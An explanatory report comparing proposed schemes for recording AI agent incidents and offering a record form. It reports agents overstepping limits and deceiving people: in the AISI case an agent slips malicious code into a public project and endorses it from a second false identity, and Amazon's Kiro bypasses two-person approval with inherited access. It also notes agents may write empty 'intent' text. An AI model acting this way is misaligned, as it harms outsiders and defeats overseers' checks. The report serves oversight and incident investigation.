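| Trajectory | Message histories | What did the user and the agent write to each other? |
| Trajectory | Reasoning tokens | What did the model write while working out each step? |
| Trajectory | Data provenance | Where did outside data come from, and in which version? |
| Trajectory | Data reads and writes | What did the agent read, and what did it change? |
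| Trajectory | Theoretical autonomy | How freely could it act by design? |
| Trajectory | Effective autonomy | How freely did it act during the event? |
| Capabilities | Trust boundaries | Which people, data and components did the design treat as trustworthy? |
| Capabilities | Available tools | Which tools could the agent have used? |
| Capabilities | Effective tool use | Which tools did it call, how, and what came back? |
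| Capabilities | Interaction with the operating system | What did it do to the computer it was running on? |
| Capabilities | Agent identity | Whose permissions was it using? |
| Capabilities | Delegation chain | Who passed the task to whom? |
| Capabilities | Authentication tokens | Which credentials opened each tool? |
| Sub-agents | Defined architecture | Which agents did the designers plan, and for what? |
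| Sub-agents | Actual architecture | Which agents took part? |
| Sub-agents | Orchestration protocols | What rules governed how agents handed over work? |
| Sub-agents | Communication logs | Which messages passed between agents? |

For autonomy, tools and architecture, the list separates what the designers allowed from what happened. Pustozerova and colleagues compare agents with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. An agent's list of tools can likewise point to a danger that played no part in the incident.

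Trust boundaries are probably the least familiar element. Suppose a logged-in user tells an agent to do something dangerous and the agent complies. One security team might call this an incident and another normal operation, depending on whether each had planned for malicious users.

The elements on sub-agents are useful when every component works as intended but the combination fails. For example, one agent might shorten a request to delete old accounts and leave out an exception, and a second agent might then carry out the shortened request exactly as written. An investigator would need the messages between the agents to find where the exception was dropped.

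No element covers the model or its version, probably because Pustozerova and colleagues want to expand existing schemes that already include them. A bigger omission is the agent's aim. The researchers want all reasoning tokens saved, partly to detect attacks on the reasoning process, but they propose no field for what an investigator infers from those tokens.

### Thirty questions about AI security incidents

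*Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier security taxonomy as a questionnaire. Four questions are about the report, 11 about the AI system, nine about the incident and four about its consequences. The last two questions are for links to related incidents and for comments.

They first asked twelve industry experts what they wanted recorded. They matched the answers with existing databases and with model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish about their models, and settled the structure in several rounds of discussion. Three of them then used it to label known incidents. Their labels were mostly consistent, but they disagreed about the type of harm and about whether an incident could affect other systems. Half of the experts had wanted the type of model recorded, but only one had suggested the system prompt, which is essential for investigating an agent.

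The questionnaire works poorly for the AISI incident. Its question on malicious intent is whether someone deliberately targeted the security of an AI system. Nobody had targeted AISI's agent, so the answer is no, even though the agent was attacking someone else's software. Bieringer and colleagues leave out the use of AI to carry out attacks, and they include no question about who the attacker was.

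Bieringer and colleagues suggest that reporters could cover several AI systems by answering the 11 system questions for each one. For an agent that directs four sub-agents, reporters would answer those questions five times and the other 19 once, giving 74 answers instead of 30. Many would be identical if all five agents used the same model. MITRE's incident-sharing scheme is similar, but Bieringer and colleagues consider it less detailed on intended use, supply chains and existing safeguards.

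### A general template and a record the agent writes itself

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template for AI incidents of every kind. The reporter sends it to an outside body, which assigns a number so that later reports can add to the first. The reporter ticks "known", "estimated" or "unknown" for dates and numbers of people affected. The reporter first describes what the system visibly did, under the instruction "Avoid causal explanations", and lists suspected causes in a separate part. This separation would suit incidents involving agents well, but the template has a single optional text box for both the system's autonomy and its tools.

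Vispute and Kadam (2026), who work at Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, propose a quite different kind of record in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*. In their Agent Execution Record, the agent itself writes down at every step why it chose the action, what it concluded from the result, and how this changes its plan.

In one example, an agent is looking into a database failure. In one run, it checks the program that accepts connections because it is working through every layer of the system in order. In another, it makes the same check because an error message pointed there. The commands and results are identical, so an investigator who has only those cannot tell which reason the agent had.

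The agent's account in the "intent" field may be wrong, as a reasoning trace may be, and Vispute and Kadam warn that an agent may also fill the field with plausible but empty text. They therefore log tool messages, shell commands and file changes separately, where the agent cannot alter them, and have a program compare these logs with the agent's record. The comparison would catch an agent that reported searching a Montreal data centre when its command went to Ashburn. It can't confirm the agent's stated reason, so an investigator should treat the "intent" field as a statement by the agent.

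Pustozerova and colleagues list a 2024 ISO/IEC specification on keeping AI systems controllable and a 2026 draft on human oversight. Neither is an incident form, but the 2024 specification allows controllers that are not people. A field for who could have stopped an agent should therefore allow for an automatic shutdown.

### Where the proposals agree and what they omit

The table compares these four proposals with the recommendations of Ezell and colleagues. "Partly" means the information appears only in a narrower or more general form.

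| | Bieringer and colleagues | Ezell and colleagues | Vispute and Kadam | Sidhu and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Security | Safety | Analysis of all runs | Any AI incident | Security |
| Who sees it | Other organisations, without names if necessary | Report readers, with full logs for investigators | The operator | An outside body | The public, researchers and courts, in different versions |
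| Type of answer | Fixed lists where possible | Logs and documents | Fixed fields containing text | Tick boxes and text | Broad categories in public |
| Model version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tool calls | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Delegation | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effective autonomy | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Agent's aim | No | Partly | Yes, in the agent's words | No | No |
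| Uncertainty | Dates only | No | The agent's own confidence | Dates and numbers | No |

The proposals agree most on identifying the model, and three of the five include detailed tool calls. Grosse, Kevin Paeth and Andreas Wespi worked on both security proposals, so the two are not independent.

Ezell and colleagues come closest to proposing a field for an inferred aim. They want developers to keep a description of what the agent was "likely trying to achieve" with its tool calls. But they do not ask for a confidence level, and developers would share the description only if an investigator requested it.

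Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They say neither database records the agent's autonomy, the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed. This claim is slightly too strong, because the AI Incident Database names harmed parties and has autonomy levels for some older incidents. The other three fields would be useful additions.

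A field for checkpoints also has to cover whether they worked, because a reporter could truthfully write that a checkpoint existed even if the agent bypassed it. In a 2025 case that Wang and colleagues describe, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. A cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

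### A compact record of who acted and why

The form below combines these proposals with lessons from the AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Replit cases. No organisation has adopted or tested it. It goes alongside an ordinary account of dates, harm and causes.

Each entry is marked "observed" (in a log or another record), "stated by the agent", "inferred" or "unknown". The first three correspond to the three grades of wording described earlier, and "unknown" is for open questions.

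| Field | What to enter | When to require it |
|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | What the agent did, to whom, and whether anyone can undo it | First report |
| Executor | The model, its version, the scaffolding and the run | First report |
| Initiator | Who set the task, and the last human input before the action | First report |
| Responsible parties | Who developed the model, ran the agent and gave it access, without a legal finding | First report |
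| Instruction status | Ordered, permitted, forbidden or unaddressed, for the operator and for any outside platform | First report |
| Supervision | Who or what could have stopped the agent, and what the operator knew on which date | Final report |
| Effective autonomy | What the agent chose without approval, and whether any checkpoint worked | Final report |
| Stated reason | What the agent wrote, when, and whether it survives in full or as a summary | Final report, if there is a trace |
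| Inferred aim | The aim, the alternative the agent passed over, and the confidence | Optional |
| Evidence used | The source of each entry | Always |
| Unknowns | What remains open, and why | Always |

### Which fields to make mandatory

Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which of their elements should be mandatory, and worry that too much administration could itself cause failures. Sidhu and colleagues would start with what a reporter can reasonably provide and leave detailed technical and causal analysis for later reports. This is sensible because the first reporter may have seen only the effect. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

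Sidhu and colleagues also make dates mandatory but accept "unknown" as an answer. The same rule would work for the fields above, provided that reporters can't use "unknown" to avoid the question. They should have to choose a reason: nobody recorded the information, someone deleted it, another party holds it, or nobody has looked yet. A regulator could then respond differently to each, for instance by requesting the log from the party that holds it.

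The inferred aim should stay optional, because a mandatory field would push people without a log to guess. Anyone who enters an aim should have to add a confidence level and the evidence for it.

### The record for the AISI pull request

The entries below cover the Mythos 5 agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public project through a pull request (a proposed code change). They draw on AISI's account and on a diagram from its technical report, which Willison (2026) describes. They also use a passage of the agent's reasoning from iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

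| Field | Entry | Mark | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Proposed a change containing malicious code, then endorsed it from a second account | Observed | AISI's diagram |
| Effect | The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm | Observed | AISI's account |
| Executor | One agent based on Mythos 5, using both accounts | Observed | AISI's diagram |
| Initiator | AISI's evaluators, who set a cyber challenge and gave no further input | Observed | AISI's account and Pignati's analysis |
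| Responsible parties | Anthropic developed the model. AISI ran the agent without cyber classifiers and gave it internet access | Observed | AISI's account |
| Instruction status, AISI | Unaddressed | Observed | AISI's account and the published prompt |
| Instruction status, GitHub | Forbidden | Observed | GitHub's confirmation to AISI |
| Supervision | No live monitoring of the run. A general security alert led staff to it on 28 July | Observed | AISI's account |
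| Effective autonomy | No person chose or approved the project, the method or the false identities | Observed | AISI's account |
| Stated reason | It would delay the endorsement so that it looked independent | Stated by the agent | Summarised reasoning in AISI's diagram |
| Stated belief | GitHub was probably "genuinely real" | Stated by the agent | Reasoning quoted by iTnews |
| Inferred aim | To get the change accepted as a way into the test network, instead of stopping | Inferred, moderate confidence | Several different methods served this end, and copies restarted in simulation continued the attack |
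| Inferred aim | To make the maintainer think that another person had checked the code | Inferred, moderate confidence | The planned delay, and the first account's public thanks for "independent verification" |
| Unknowns | Whether the agent believed that the maintainer was outside the exercise. Nobody has established this yet | Unknown | AISI calls its analysis mixed and ongoing |

The label "observed" describes the type of evidence but not who checked it. Most of these entries depend on AISI, which both ran the test and wrote the account. AISI plans an independent review by METR.

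A hurried reader could easily misread the agent's stated belief. The agent wrote that GitHub was real, but iTnews reports that it still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. The quotation is therefore not enough to record that the agent knew it was deceiving an outsider.

Confidence in the first aim is only moderate because the restarted copies show that the agent persisted, but not what it was aiming for. A more direct test would be to give copies another way into the test network and see whether they drop the code change. The main weakness for the second aim is that only a summary of the reasoning is public.

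### Burden, false precision, privacy and age

Bieringer and colleagues expected people to call their questionnaire a bureaucratic burden. They reply that reporters can reuse model cards, and that the questionnaire is an ideal list from which others could choose a minimum. Reusing model cards helps only a little with agents, because a model card cannot describe what happened in a run. Automation would probably save more work. The scaffolding could fill in the model version, times, tool calls and stated reason, leaving people to judge the instruction status, supervision and aim.

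A confidence level can also look more scientific than it is. Vispute and Kadam want to compare agents' confidence scores with the verdicts of human experts, and organisations could similarly check their investigators' confidence levels against later evidence. If that evidence overturned 30 of 100 "high" entries, the investigators would be using the word too generously. Until someone does this check, the levels are useful mainly for ranking claims within one record.

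Exact numbers carry the same risk. The program that checks an Agent Execution Record produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.98 would mean that the recorded actions match the independent logs almost perfectly, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the agent's reasons are 98 percent reliable.

Sidhu and colleagues require the reporter's name, while Bieringer and colleagues allow anonymous reports. The receiving body could keep the name for follow-up questions and remove it from every copy it shares. It also has to remove the stated reason and the evidence from public copies, because both may contain private text.

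Even the remaining categories could identify a company. Four instruction statuses, four levels of autonomy and ten industries make 160 possible combinations. A database with 487 records, the size of the registry Kumar and colleagues built, would average about three records per combination, and some combinations would have only one. Pustozerova and colleagues note that methods for protecting such data can remove rare combinations from the published figures. This could hide new kinds of agent failure, which are rare at first.

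Forms also go out of date quickly. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a taxonomy of incidents by AI method would now put most incidents under "other" if it had been written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Their own template's list of intended uses includes facial recognition and content generation but not software development or security testing, so the Replit and AISI agents would both be "other".

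The questions about who set the task and what the instructions covered should stay useful longer, because they don't depend on how the agent works. The field for the agent's stated reason may become outdated sooner, since future models may not produce reasoning that people can read. Each record should therefore include the version of the form used.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that categories based on the interaction between people and agents can last. They checked 280 incidents outside their original selection and found 23 that belonged in the study, all of which fitted their existing 12 types of failure. But their collection contains no incidents involving agents that work for parties with conflicting interests, and they think those are the most likely to need a new type.

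### How to spot a badly completed record

Suppose a reviewer receives this entry for the AISI case: "A rogue AI attacked GitHub because of a misconfigured prompt. Unknowns: none." The entry names the wrong target, which was a project hosted on GitHub. "A rogue AI" does not identify the model, and it leaves out AISI's decisions about internet access and safeguards. AISI itself says the misconfigured prompt does not fully explain the behaviour. AISI was also uncertain about what the agent believed, so "Unknowns: none" is wrong.

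Other warning signs are easy to check without technical knowledge:

- The record marks a sentence as "observed" although it contains a verb such as "ignored" or "pretended".
- The only evidence for an aim is something the agent wrote after the event.
- Every run has the same effective autonomy, which suggests that the reporter copied it from a product description.
- The affected parties include only users. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template focuses on users, so a reporter who followed it could leave out the maintainer in the AISI case.
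- Many entries are "unknown", but none gives a reason.

The reviewer should then choose a few "observed" entries and find the log items they are based on. If an agent drafted the record, the reviewer needs logs that the agent could not change.

For the inferred aim, a second person should read the evidence and write down their own answer before seeing the first person's. If the two still disagree after discussing the evidence, the record should include both answers and the basis for each.
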